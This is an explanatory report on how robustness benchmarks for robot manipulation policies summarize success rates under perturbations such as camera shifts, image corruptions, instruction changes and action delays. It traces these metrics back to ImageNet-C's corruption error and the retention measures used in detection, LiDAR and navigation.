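# Summary metrics for the robustness of robot manipulation policies, and what they take from image corruption benchmarks

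## What does a robustness benchmark for robot policies measure?

A robustness benchmark for robot manipulation measures how often a robot still completes its task after conditions change, for example when the camera has moved, the image is blurred, the instruction is reworded, or commands reach the motors late. Researchers measure a success rate for each change, often at several strengths, so a single policy can have dozens of success rates. They then summarize these in one or a few numbers, for which they can take the average, take the worst case, or divide by the success rate on the unchanged task. The choice of method can change which policy ranks as more robust.

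A robustness benchmark for robot policies tests a learned function, called a policy, that takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and gripper, and usually a written instruction, and outputs movements for the arm. Most of the policies discussed below learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a model pretrained on images and text. Two that appear often are OpenVLA-OFT and Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

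One attempt at one task is an episode. When it ends, a checking routine inspects the scene (is the bowl on the plate?) and records a success or a failure, with nothing in between. Over N episodes the success rate is

S = (1/N) Σ xᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Success rate counts a policy that misses a handle by a millimetre as a failure, the same as one that knocks the dishes off the table. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, describes success rate as the dominant metric in the field and argues that papers should also report the number of runs, a description of the failures and some statistics.

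Nearly all of this testing happens in simulation because it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of episodes. The most common base is LIBERO, in which a simulated Franka Panda arm works through four suites of ten tasks each, such as putting ketchup in a basket or turning on a stove. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Scores are now clustered near the maximum. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released policies and got averages between 96.5 and 98.1 per cent. A score that high is also weak evidence that a policy is capable. Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately small network that cannot read instructions (it looks each task up by number), and it came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four suites.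 They add that a capable policy would score high too.

### Why a policy near 97 per cent can fail when the camera moves

The policy X-VLA succeeds in 97.6 per cent of ordinary LIBERO episodes. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same but remounted the scene camera at other positions around the workspace, still aimed at it. They tested five strengths of shift, from 5 to 50 degrees of arc, and X-VLA's average success rate across them was 29.5 per cent. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that a shift of only 15 degrees cut the success rate of a conventional VLA, trained from a single viewpoint, to 6.3 per cent.

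This happens because of how the demonstrations were recorded. If the camera never moved, an object at a given spot in the image was always at the same spot on the table, so a policy can learn to map pixels to arm movements without accounting for the camera's position. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes the failure as the same physical scene producing a different image, and therefore a different action, when the camera moves. Errors then accumulate because each wrong movement takes the arm further from anything in the training data.

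The robot's other sensor readings may not help the policy. When Cui and colleagues fully corrupted the hand pose reported to OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate on one LIBERO suite stayed at 97.0 per cent, which suggests that the policy locates the arm from the camera images. X-VLA lost less than a percentage point when every command was executed in a frame rotated by 2 to 25 degrees, a fault that does not corrupt the images. So a policy can be almost unaffected by one change and fail almost completely under another, and its score on the unchanged tasks does not show which changes will make it fail.

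### The table behind the summary numbers

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) defines a perturbation factor as a property of the scene, such as object colour or lighting, that a tester can change without changing the task. The policy's inputs x then follow a different distribution than in training, p(x_test) ≠ p(x_train), but the right action for a given input stays the same. Later benchmarks use a broader and more useful definition that also covers instructions, sensor readings and delayed commands.

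Many benchmarks also apply a factor at several ordered strengths, called severity levels. S(p, f, s) is the success rate of policy p under factor f at severity level s, and C(p) is its clean success, the success rate with nothing perturbed. A cell is one combination of factor and level. S(p, f) is the mean of S(p, f, s) over the levels of factor f, or the success rate under f if the benchmark has no levels.

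The summary numbers are all functions of this table:

- The absolute drop is C − S, in percentage points.
- Retention is S/C, and the relative success drop is 1 − S/C.
- A macro-average gives each factor equal weight; a pooled average gives each episode equal weight.
- Worst-factor success is the smallest S(p, f), and worst-cell success the smallest S(p, f, s).

Researchers in image classification faced the same problem earlier with ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs, and some practices in robotics come from that work.

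### Four benchmarks

COLOSSEUM predates most current VLAs and is now mainly of historical interest. Pumacay and colleagues took 20 tasks from RLBench, an older collection of simulated tasks, and varied 14 factors, including the colour, texture and size of objects, the lighting, the camera pose, friction, and stray objects on the table. They drew each change at random from a range, so there are no severity levels. Each test set has 25 episodes, so one episode changes the success rate by four percentage points. Some factors do not apply to every task (opening a drawer, for example, involves no second, receiving object), so the averages for different factors cover different tasks. The leaderboard ranks policies by their percentage change from the unperturbed score.

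*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) moves to ManiSkill, a simulator that runs many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor. It has 28 tasks, 12 of them for two arms, and 19 perturbations, one of which applies all the others together. Each pair of task and perturbation gets 200 episodes. Clean success on the single-arm tasks averages only 21.2 per cent for π0.5 and 29.2 per cent for ACT, a smaller policy without pretraining, so a perturbation can't lower it much. The average change reported for each perturbation therefore excludes tasks with a clean success rate below 10 per cent.

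The language tests in Colosseum V2 also show that a high success rate in a cell is not always desirable. One perturbation removes the instruction, and another replaces it with the instruction for a different task, but success still means completing the original task. ACT's results hardly changed under either perturbation, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores the instruction.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the LIBERO tasks and generates variants of them along seven factors: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background texture, image noise and object layout. The final benchmark has 10,030 variants, and the number per factor ranges from 1,076 for background texture to 1,601 for image noise. Policies usually get one episode per variant, so the overall score weights each factor by its number of variants, as *MachEmbodied-U0*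 (2026), a report on a newer policy, points out.

LIBERO-Plus sorts its variants into Levels 1 to 5 by how many of four reference policies solved them, from all four at Level 1 to none at Level 5. The levels therefore don't measure the physical strength of a change, and the success of those four policies necessarily falls with each level. Fei and colleagues also removed variants that all or most of their baseline policies could solve, which makes the final set harder than a random draw of the same changes. The rates below are percentages from their analysis before that filtering.

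| Policy | Clean | Camera | Robot start | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

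OpenVLA-OFT loses 4.7 points when the background changes and 59.9 when the arm starts in a different pose. Its macro-average over the seven factors is 72.9 per cent (own calculation from the published rates), which is close to its rates for noise and layout but far above its rate for robot start. The second row shows a version trained without the wrist camera. This version does far worse when the scene camera moves, no worse with a new background, and slightly better when the arm's starting pose changes.

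LIBERO-Plus figures depend on which table they come from. On the final benchmark, the same OpenVLA-OFT scores 31.9 per cent when the robot's starting state changes and 93.3 per cent when the background changes, with a pooled total of 69.6 per cent. Policies have also improved since then. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 89.6 per cent, with 84.8 per cent under camera changes.

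*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of S(p, f, s). It groups 22 factors by where they enter the control loop: ten in vision, four in language, three in the robot's sense of its own position, three in the execution of actions and two in the environment. Each factor has three severity levels with stated physical settings, such as action delays of one, three and five control steps. This gives 66 cells, each covering the same 40 tasks with five random seeds, or 200 episodes. With 200 clean episodes added, the total is 13,400 episodes per policy and 93,800 for the seven policies tested. Because all cells are the same size, the pooled average and the macro-average are equal. Under the three levels of motion blur, π0.5 has success rates of 65.0, 34.5 and 0.5 per cent, compared with 97.0 per cent in clean episodes.

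Some of these results call for caution. JPEG compression at quality 90 is barely visible, yet π0.5's success rate falls to 74.5 per cent under it. The mildest settings of brightness, shadow, Gaussian noise and joint-reading noise all leave the rate between 74.0 and 76.0 per cent. It seems unlikely that five such different changes would each lower success by 21 to 23 points, especially when the rate is 93.0 per cent with five extra objects on the table. Something other than the named factor may differ between the clean and perturbed runs, in which case the drops from clean success are partly an artefact.

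LIBERO-MOR also conflicts with LIBERO-RIG on the effect of noise in the reported hand pose. At the strongest LIBERO-MOR setting, this noise takes OpenVLA-OFT down to 11.5 per cent, whereas Cui and colleagues found no loss from corrupting the same reading. They did see a fall from 96.0 to 47.0 per cent when 2 centimetres of noise reached the controller's own estimate of the arm. Perhaps the two benchmarks inject the noise at different points and so measure different things under nearly the same name, although Chen and colleagues describe theirs as a change to the policy's inputs.

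### Ranking, diagnosis and deployment

One reason to summarize such a table is to rank policies, either for a leaderboard or to help a researcher choose which one to build on. A ranking requires a single score with the same weights for everyone, and enough episodes that luck does not decide the order. *AnyRank* (2026), which treats ranking as a statistical problem, notes that a few extra successes by chance can reverse the order of two policies with similar success rates.

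A developer deciding what to fix needs a separate success rate for each kind of change, because a single score is close to useless for that purpose. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) has the best LIBERO-Plus total of those compared there, 87.8 per cent. It succeeds in 96.2 per cent of episodes with a changed robot start but only 60.9 per cent with a changed camera, 14.9 points behind the best competitor on that factor. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), training on LIBERO-Plus's own training set largely removed a similar weakness, raising success with a changed camera from 58.1 to 95.4 per cent. The rate for one factor therefore depends heavily on the training data, and anyone comparing policies needs to state whether they were trained on that kind of change.

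A buyer deciding whether to use a policy in a particular building needs absolute success rates under the conditions there, and probably a minimum rate for every likely condition. If the camera is bolted to the wall, a weakness to camera moves may hardly matter, but if the network is slow, action delay matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their equal weights. Success rates also don't show how serious a failure would be, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading such scores as safety certification because they omit the severity of collisions and the nearness of people. They also decline to merge their measures into one score because, they argue, no objective weighting exists. A buyer can choose weights to suit the site, whereas a leaderboard has to use the same weights for everyone.

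## How did ImageNet-C score robustness, and how did its method reach robots?

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C to test image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 object classes, and corrupted them in 75 ways. Each classifier then had 75 error rates, which they needed to combine into a single number to compare classifiers. Researchers in object detection, driving and robot navigation later reused many of the corruptions but changed the scoring at almost every step.

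The 75 error rates come from 15 corruptions at five severity levels. Three corruptions add noise, four blur the picture, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Their effects range from hard to notice to nearly destroying the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Several robot benchmarks later used some of these four as test conditions.

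### From 75 error rates to one number

A classifier's error is the share of images for which its first choice of label is wrong. Let E(m, c, s) be the error of classifier m under corruption c at severity s, and E(m) its error on clean images. The corruption error (CE) adds up the five errors for one corruption and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

CE(m, c) = Σₛ E(m, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

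The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions:

mCE(m) = (1/15) Σ_c CE(m, c)

Papers usually print both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction and a lower score is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error puts corruptions of different difficulty on a common scale. AlexNet's average error ranges from 56.5 per cent under brightness changes to 92.3 per cent under impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour). Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE becomes the ordinary average error. But the choice of baseline affects the result, because dividing by its errors implicitly gives more weight to the corruptions it handles best. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, report the ordinary average alongside mCE. They take their AlexNet figures from another group's paper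 and note that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so small differences in mCE between papers may come from the reference figures or the image processing.

### Relative corruption error

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images, even if its error rises steeply once the images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a measure that counts only the rise:

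Relative CE(m, c) = Σₛ [E(m, c, s) − E(m)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet)]

The relative mCE is also an average over corruptions. The printed formula lacks the brackets, so a reader could wrongly subtract the clean error once from the sum over the five severities instead of once at each severity.

The published scores show that the clean error is subtracted at every severity, rather than once from the sum. Under JPEG compression, AlexNet's average error is 60.7 per cent. SqueezeNet, another classifier, has a corruption error of 134 there, which means its average error is 134 per cent of AlexNet's, or about 81.3 per cent. On clean images, AlexNet's error is 43.5 per cent and SqueezeNet's is 41.8 per cent. Subtracting these at every severity gives 39.5 / 17.2, or about 230 per cent, and the paper reports 229. Subtracting them only once would give about 140 per cent (own calculation).

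An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures can disagree. It has two corruptions instead of 15, and the entries are error rates in per cent.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, blur | 40 | 64 | 72 | 80 | 88 | 96 | 400 |
| New classifier, blur | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Reference, JPEG | 40 | 42 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 58 | 250 |
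| New classifier, JPEG | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 175 |

The corruption errors are 250/400 = 62.5 per cent for blur and 175/250 = 70 per cent for JPEG, so the mCE is 66.25. The relative version subtracts five times the clean error from each sum. This gives (250 − 100)/(400 − 200) = 75 per cent for blur and (175 − 100)/(250 − 200) = 150 per cent for JPEG, so the relative mCE is 112.5. The new classifier makes fewer errors than the reference in every cell but has a worse relative score, because JPEG compression raises its error by an average of 15 points and the reference's by only 10.

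### What the scores showed in 2019

The real results follow the same pattern. The table lists some of the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, all trained only on clean images.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
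| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a much deeper network, mCE falls from 100 to 76.7 while relative mCE rises slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed over this period and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better general accuracy. The two later designs in the last rows do improve on AlexNet on both measures.

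The raw errors behind these scores are easier to interpret. AlexNet's error rises by 35.4 points, from 43.5 per cent on clean images to an average of 78.9 per cent on corrupted ones. ResNet-50's rises by 37.1 points, from 23.9 to about 61.0 per cent (own calculation from the published scores). By this measure ResNet-50, the newer network, is slightly less robust. It is more robust when measured by the share of clean accuracy kept on corrupted images, which is 51 per cent for ResNet-50 and 37 per cent for AlexNet. Both measures are called "relative", and most of the later work described below uses the share of accuracy kept.

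SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small, is an early example of an outlier that can't be seen in the average. Fourteen of its 15 corruption errors are between 97 and 109, but its error for JPEG compression is 134. Without JPEG, its mCE would be about 102.4 instead of 104.4 (own calculation). The mCE alone therefore doesn't show that SqueezeNet is particularly weak on one of the most common image formats.

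SqueezeNet's raw error, however, is highest under impulse noise, where it averages about 97 per cent, compared with about 81 per cent under JPEG compression (own calculation). AlexNet does nearly as badly under impulse noise, so SqueezeNet's score there is an unremarkable 105. JPEG compression stands out only in comparison with AlexNet. Which corruption counts as a classifier's worst therefore depends on whether its errors are divided by those of a reference classifier.

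### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish their subject from adversarial robustness, which was getting most of the attention at the time. An adversarial attack is a small distortion that someone computes for a particular classifier in order to make it fail. In their notation, slightly simplified, the two quantities are

corruption robustness = 𝔼_c [ P(m(c(x)) = y) ]

adversarial robustness = min_{‖δ‖ < b} P(m(x + δ) = y)

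Here x is an image and y its correct label. The expectation 𝔼_c averages over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the world. The minimum covers every distortion δ smaller than a budget b, so it gives the accuracy under the most damaging one.

The benchmark follows this definition only loosely. Nobody knows how often frost affects camera images compared with motion blur, and mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight after dividing the model's error on each by AlexNet's.

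Worst-factor success in a robot benchmark falls between the two definitions. It is the lowest success rate over a fixed list of changes, which the benchmark's designers chose without any particular policy in mind. A policy with good worst-factor success can still fail badly under a change not on the list or under a deliberate attack.

### Object detection and driving

The first step toward robots was object detection, in which a program draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities to three detection datasets, including one of street scenes. Their motivation was self-driving cars in bad weather. They measured performance P as average precision, a score on which higher is better, and dropped AlexNet from the formulas:

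mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σₛ P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is a plain average, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) is what this report calls retention. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC but also requires the clean score and rPC, so that readers can tell a gain in general performance from a gain in robustness.

mPC and rPC can rank the same detectors differently. Michaelis and colleagues trained the same detector separately on ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, on versions repainted in the style of artworks, and on both together. Training on the repainted images alone gave the highest rPC (65.6 per cent, against 50.2 for ordinary photographs) but the lowest mPC (14.1, against 18.2), because that detector performed poorly even on clean images. Training on both gave the highest mPC, 20.4, with an rPC of 58.9 per cent. The next section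 discusses whether retention measures robustness at all in such cases.

Michaelis and colleagues also found no simple relationship between how much a corruption changes the pixels and how much it harms detection. The detector performed fairly well under fog and brightness changes, which alter the whole image but leave local shapes intact. Impulse noise changes few pixels but greatly reduced performance. Severity 3 of one corruption is therefore not equivalent to severity 3 of another, and an average over severities depends on where the designers happened to set the levels.

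The most lasting contribution of "Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection" to robotics may be a Python package called imagecorruptions. The package adapts the original ImageNet-C corruption code, which worked only for images of certain sizes, to images of any size. A robotics group can use it to corrupt camera images with a few lines of code, and at least one manipulation paper has done so.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, carried the scoring over to the LiDAR sensors on self-driving cars, which measure distance with laser pulses. Most of the ImageNet-C corruptions make no sense for such a sensor, so they designed eight of their own, such as fog, wet ground, missing laser beams and interference from other cars' sensors, each at three severities. They kept mCE almost unchanged:

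CE(m, i) = Σₛ [1 − Acc(m, i, s)] / Σₛ [1 − Acc(baseline, i, s)]

Acc is the usual accuracy score for the task, and the baseline is CenterPoint for detectors and MinkUNet for models that label every point in the scan. 1 − Acc is the distance from a perfect score and no longer strictly an error rate, since these scores measure such things as the overlap between predicted and true regions.

Alongside mCE, Kong and colleagues report a mean resilience rate, which is the corrupted score divided by the model's own clean score, averaged over corruptions. Among the 34 models they tested, better clean accuracy often went with a better mCE, while resilience rates stayed flat or got worse. They describe some of the newest models as less robust than the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich had found much the same in image classifiers four years earlier, although they measured decline by subtraction, whereas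 Kong and colleagues used division.

### Navigation, where the difficulty of a corruption changes

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2021) tested simulated robots that drive through apartments. The two tasks were to reach given coordinates and to find an object such as a television. Four of the seven visual corruptions come from ImageNet-C: motion blur, defocus blur, and two of the extras, spatter and speckle noise. The other three are low light, a narrower field of view and a cracked lens. *RobustNav* also included four corruptions of the robot's movement, which have no counterpart in photographs, such as a drift to one side or a motor that cannot turn left.

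Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared how the same visual corruptions affect image classification and robot navigation. The robot's image encoder was ResNet-18, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so they could measure both the classifier's accuracy on corrupted photographs and the robot's success. The table gives both in per cent for the four corruptions taken from ImageNet-C, at severity 5. The robot used a colour camera to navigate to coordinates.

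| Condition | Photographs classified correctly | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.8 | 98.8 |
| Spatter | 19.7 | 33.6 |
| Motion blur | 10.1 | 95.7 |
| Defocus blur | 9.4 | 75.9 |
| Speckle noise | 7.8 | 67.4 |

Of the four corruptions, spatter harms the classifier least and the robot by far the most. Under motion blur, the classifier loses about 86 per cent of its accuracy, while the robot loses about 3 per cent of its success (own calculation). A likely reason is that the robot also has a position sensor and a compass, so it needs the camera mainly to avoid obstacles, and blurred walls are still recognizable.

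This is a strong argument against reusing AlexNet's errors for robots. Those errors measure how hard a corruption makes it to name an object, which is evidently a poor guide to how hard it makes a physical task. Even within navigation, the difficulty depends on the robot's sensors. Success under spatter was 98.9 per cent when the robot also had an uncorrupted depth camera.

For each corruption, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report the success rate and success weighted by path length (SPL), without combining the results into one score. SPL multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the robot's route, up to a maximum of 1. It can show damage that the success rate does not. Under one model of noisy wheel movement, success fell only from 98.8 to 96.0 per cent, while SPL fell from 83.1 to 67.8, because the robot usually still arrived but took a longer route.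 In manipulation, the success rate alone would likewise not show that a policy now needs three tries to grasp a cup.

A later navigation benchmark does have a single score. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, adapted image corruptions from ImageNet-C and from an earlier navigation project, and added faults in the depth camera and changes to the written instructions. Each image or depth corruption has one chosen intensity per dataset instead of a series of levels. Their performance retention score is

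PRS(a) = (1/K) Σₖ m(a, k) / m(a, clean)

where m is either success rate or SPL, a is the navigating agent, and K is the number of corruptions. An agent called VLFM, which searches for named objects, scores 0.94, and Uni-NaVid, which follows written directions, scores 0.64 on one dataset. These agents do different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

PRS, the resilience rate of Kong and colleagues and the rPC of Michaelis and colleagues are all retention under different names (own derivation). Every term in the PRS sum is divided by the same clean score, so dividing before or after averaging gives the same result. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues give the range of PRS as 0 to 1, but it can exceed 1 when an agent does better under a corruption. In RobustNav's object search, for example, one kind of movement noise raised success from 31.1 to 32.5 per cent. Jiang, Chaudhary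 and colleagues also caution that PRS becomes uninformative for agents that rarely succeed even without corruption.

### StableVLA and manipulation

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested robot arm policies on corrupted images. They state that they followed ImageNet-C's corruption protocol, and they generated the images with the imagecorruptions package. Their policy, also called StableVLA, is a small VLA with a redesigned link between its image encoder and its language model, intended to filter out visual noise. They compared it on LIBERO with OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and VLA-Adapter, the policy that StableVLA modifies.

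Fu and colleagues used all 19 corruptions in the package, the original 15 and the four extras, with 500 episodes per suite in each condition. They ran glass blur on only one of the four suites because it took so long to compute at every step. They also left out severities 1 and 2 to concentrate on hard conditions, so their averages are probably lower than they would be over all five levels. They mention mCE as the standard metric for classifiers but replace it with success rate, which they consider the natural measure for a policy.

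Their main table gives the average success over all corruptions at each severity. For a comparison by type of corruption they use a radar chart, in which each corruption has its own axis. The score on an axis takes two steps. In the notation of the previous section, with q running over the policies in the chart,

R(p, f) = [C(p) + S(p, f, 3) + S(p, f, 4) + S(p, f, 5)] / 4

radar score(p, f) = R(p, f) / max_q R(q, f)

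The average treats the clean success rate as a fourth severity level, and the best policy on each axis gets exactly 1. The table below shows the calculation for Gaussian blur on the LIBERO-Object suite. Success rates are in per cent, and the last two columns were calculated for this report.

| Policy | Clean | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Radar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA | 98.8 | 84.4 | 45.4 | 2.4 | 57.8 | 1.00 |
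| π0.5 | 99.4 | 88.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 0.86 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4 | 53.0 | 35.0 | 4.6 | 47.8 | 0.83 |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.8 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.2 | 0.54 |

StableVLA has a perfect radar score here, although it fails almost every time at severity 5. VLA-Adapter scores more than half of the maximum, although it never succeeds at severities 4 and 5. If it had also failed at severity 3, its clean success alone would still have given it a score of 0.42. The chart is reasonable for seeing which of these four policies does best under each corruption, but a score near 1 does not mean that a policy withstands the corruption. The scores would also change if someone added a better policy to the chart.

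One cell in the published data looks wrong. On the LIBERO-Goal suite, π0.5 succeeds in 97.2 per cent of clean episodes, 8.2 per cent with brightness at severity 3, and 97.2 per cent with brightness at severity 4. The 8.2 is probably a mistake for something like 98.2. It lowers the published average for that severity from about 92.2 to 87.2 per cent and, under the stated formula, the policy's radar score for brightness from about 0.99 to 0.76 (own calculation). The order of the policies in the main table stays the same, but someone who saw only the averages could not notice the problem.

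For tests on a real robot, Fu and colleagues switched to the absolute drop. They added digital noise and blur to the camera images, and smeared oil on the lens or covered it with plastic. They ran ten trials per task in each setting. StableVLA had the smallest average drop in all four tasks. When packing a doll into a box, for example, it lost 14.2 points, compared with 41.7 for π0.5.

But π0.5 had a higher success rate than StableVLA on all four tasks without corruption, and on three of them with corruption. In picking and placing objects, π0.5's success rate fell from 100 to about 70 per cent and StableVLA's from 80 to 62.5 per cent (own calculation). These differences are uncertain because there were so few trials, but they still give someone choosing a policy for that task more reason to pick π0.5, even though its success rate fell further.

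### Documented borrowing and mere resemblance

Published statements link ImageNet-C to robot manipulation through reused code. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined the corruptions, Michaelis and colleagues adapted the code, and Fu and colleagues used the adapted version on a robot arm. The navigation benchmarks also cite ImageNet-C as a source of their corruptions, and Kong and colleagues cite it as the source of their scoring.

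Other work on manipulation resembles ImageNet-C but is less clearly based on it. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and a smaller policy, SmolVLA, against a black square in the middle of the image, Gaussian noise, water drops, and black lines over 20 or 50 per cent of the picture. The paper presents these as models of hardware faults and dirty lenses, and only Gaussian noise is also one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. With lines over half the image, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 90 to 2 per cent, which the paper reports as a relative change of −97.78 per cent. With Gaussian noise, it fell only to 87 per cent.

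They also tested each policy with a module that repairs the image first, and they divided those results by the policy's clean success without the module. SmolVLA succeeds in 43 per cent of clean LIBERO episodes alone and 33 per cent with the module. With the black square, SmolVLA with the module succeeds in 11 per cent, a relative change of −74 per cent from 43. Measured from its own clean score of 33, the change would be −67 per cent (own calculation). Using the score without the module as the reference makes sense for deciding whether to install the module, because it counts the harm that the module does to clean images.

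COLOSSEUM, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR also share features with ImageNet-C, such as COLOSSEUM's percentage changes and LIBERO-MOR's severity levels. LIBERO-Plus bases its levels on four reference policies, which gauge how hard a change is, a little like AlexNet in ImageNet-C. These similarities are not evidence of borrowing, because dividing by a starting value is obvious and roboticists had their own tradition of varying colours, textures and physical properties in simulation, mostly to train policies that would work on real robots.

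### What changed on the way to robots

| Summary | What it averages | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mCE | Error | AlexNet's error on the same corruption |
| ImageNet-C, relative mCE | Rise in error | AlexNet's rise on the same corruption |
| Object detection, mPC | Average precision | Nothing |
| Object detection, rPC | Average precision | The detector's own clean score |
| Robo3D, mCE | Distance from a perfect score | A baseline's distance on the same corruption |
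| Robo3D, resilience rate | Accuracy score | The model's own clean score |
| NavTrust, PRS | Success rate or SPL | The agent's own clean score |
| StableVLA, radar score | Success rate, including clean episodes | The best policy's average on the same corruption |

The largest change is in the last column. Both metrics divide by a reference, but they correct for different things. Dividing by AlexNet's error corrects for the difficulty of the corruption. That error differs between fog and noise but is the same for every classifier, so the division cannot change the order of the classifiers within a single corruption. Retention corrects for the policy's starting level. Its denominator varies only by policy, so it does not change the relative weight of the corruptions, but it can reverse the order of two policies under a single corruption.

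The move from error to success also matters when scores are ratios. Average success is simply 100 per cent minus average error. But if one policy fails in 2 per cent of episodes and another in 4 per cent, the second fails twice as often, while its success rate is only about 2 per cent lower.

Ratios of failures also have a practical problem, because a good policy may hardly fail under a mild corruption. On LIBERO-Object with JPEG compression, StableVLA failed in 26 of 1,500 episodes and VLA-Adapter in 20. If VLA-Adapter replaced AlexNet as the reference, StableVLA's corruption error would be 130 (own calculation). That is almost as high as SqueezeNet's 134, but SqueezeNet's score came from a gap of more than 20 percentage points, while StableVLA's would come from a difference of six episodes. AlexNet worked well as a reference partly because it was wrong more than half the time on every corruption.

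Finally, a classifier makes one decision per image, whereas a policy makes a long series of them, and each action affects what the camera sees next. A small loss of reliability at each step can therefore greatly reduce the success rate. As an invented example, if an episode has 100 independent steps and any mistake is fatal, a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step gives a success rate of about 90 per cent, while a 1 per cent chance gives about 37 per cent.

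Some of the navigation results are consistent with errors accumulating. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that robots with only a colour camera did about equally well on short and long routes in clean conditions, but under corruption they did worse as the routes got longer. This isn't proof, because longer routes may also be harder in other ways. Unlike a classifier, a robot can also recover from a mistake, for instance by getting a better view a moment later.

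CALVIN, a second benchmark in the StableVLA study, allows a rough estimate of the effect. Each trial is a chain of five subtasks, and the policy can attempt each one only after completing the one before. StableVLA completes 4.17 subtasks on average in clean conditions and 1.49 with speckle noise at severity 4, a retention of 36 per cent. If every subtask had the same independent chance of success q, the expected number completed would be q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵. Solving for q gives about 0.94 in clean conditions and 0.62 with noise, so retention for a single subtask would be about 66 per cent (own calculation). The same policy under the same noise has much lower retention on the full chain than on one subtask, which makes retention hard to compare between benchmarks with short and long tasks.

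## Does relative success drop measure robustness or starting skill?

Relative success drop is the share of a policy's clean success that it loses under perturbation. Researchers divide by clean success to compare policies that start from different levels, but this removes only part of the effect of starting skill, so the result reflects both skill and robustness. A policy can also show no drop without being robust, for example when the instructions are reworded but the policy never used them.

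As before, the absolute drop is C − S and retention is S / C, where C is clean success and S is now the average success under perturbation. A policy that goes from 80 to 60 per cent has an absolute drop of 20 points, a retention of 75 per cent and a relative drop of 25 per cent. Some papers call both the 20 and the 25 a percentage loss, so readers have to check which one is meant.

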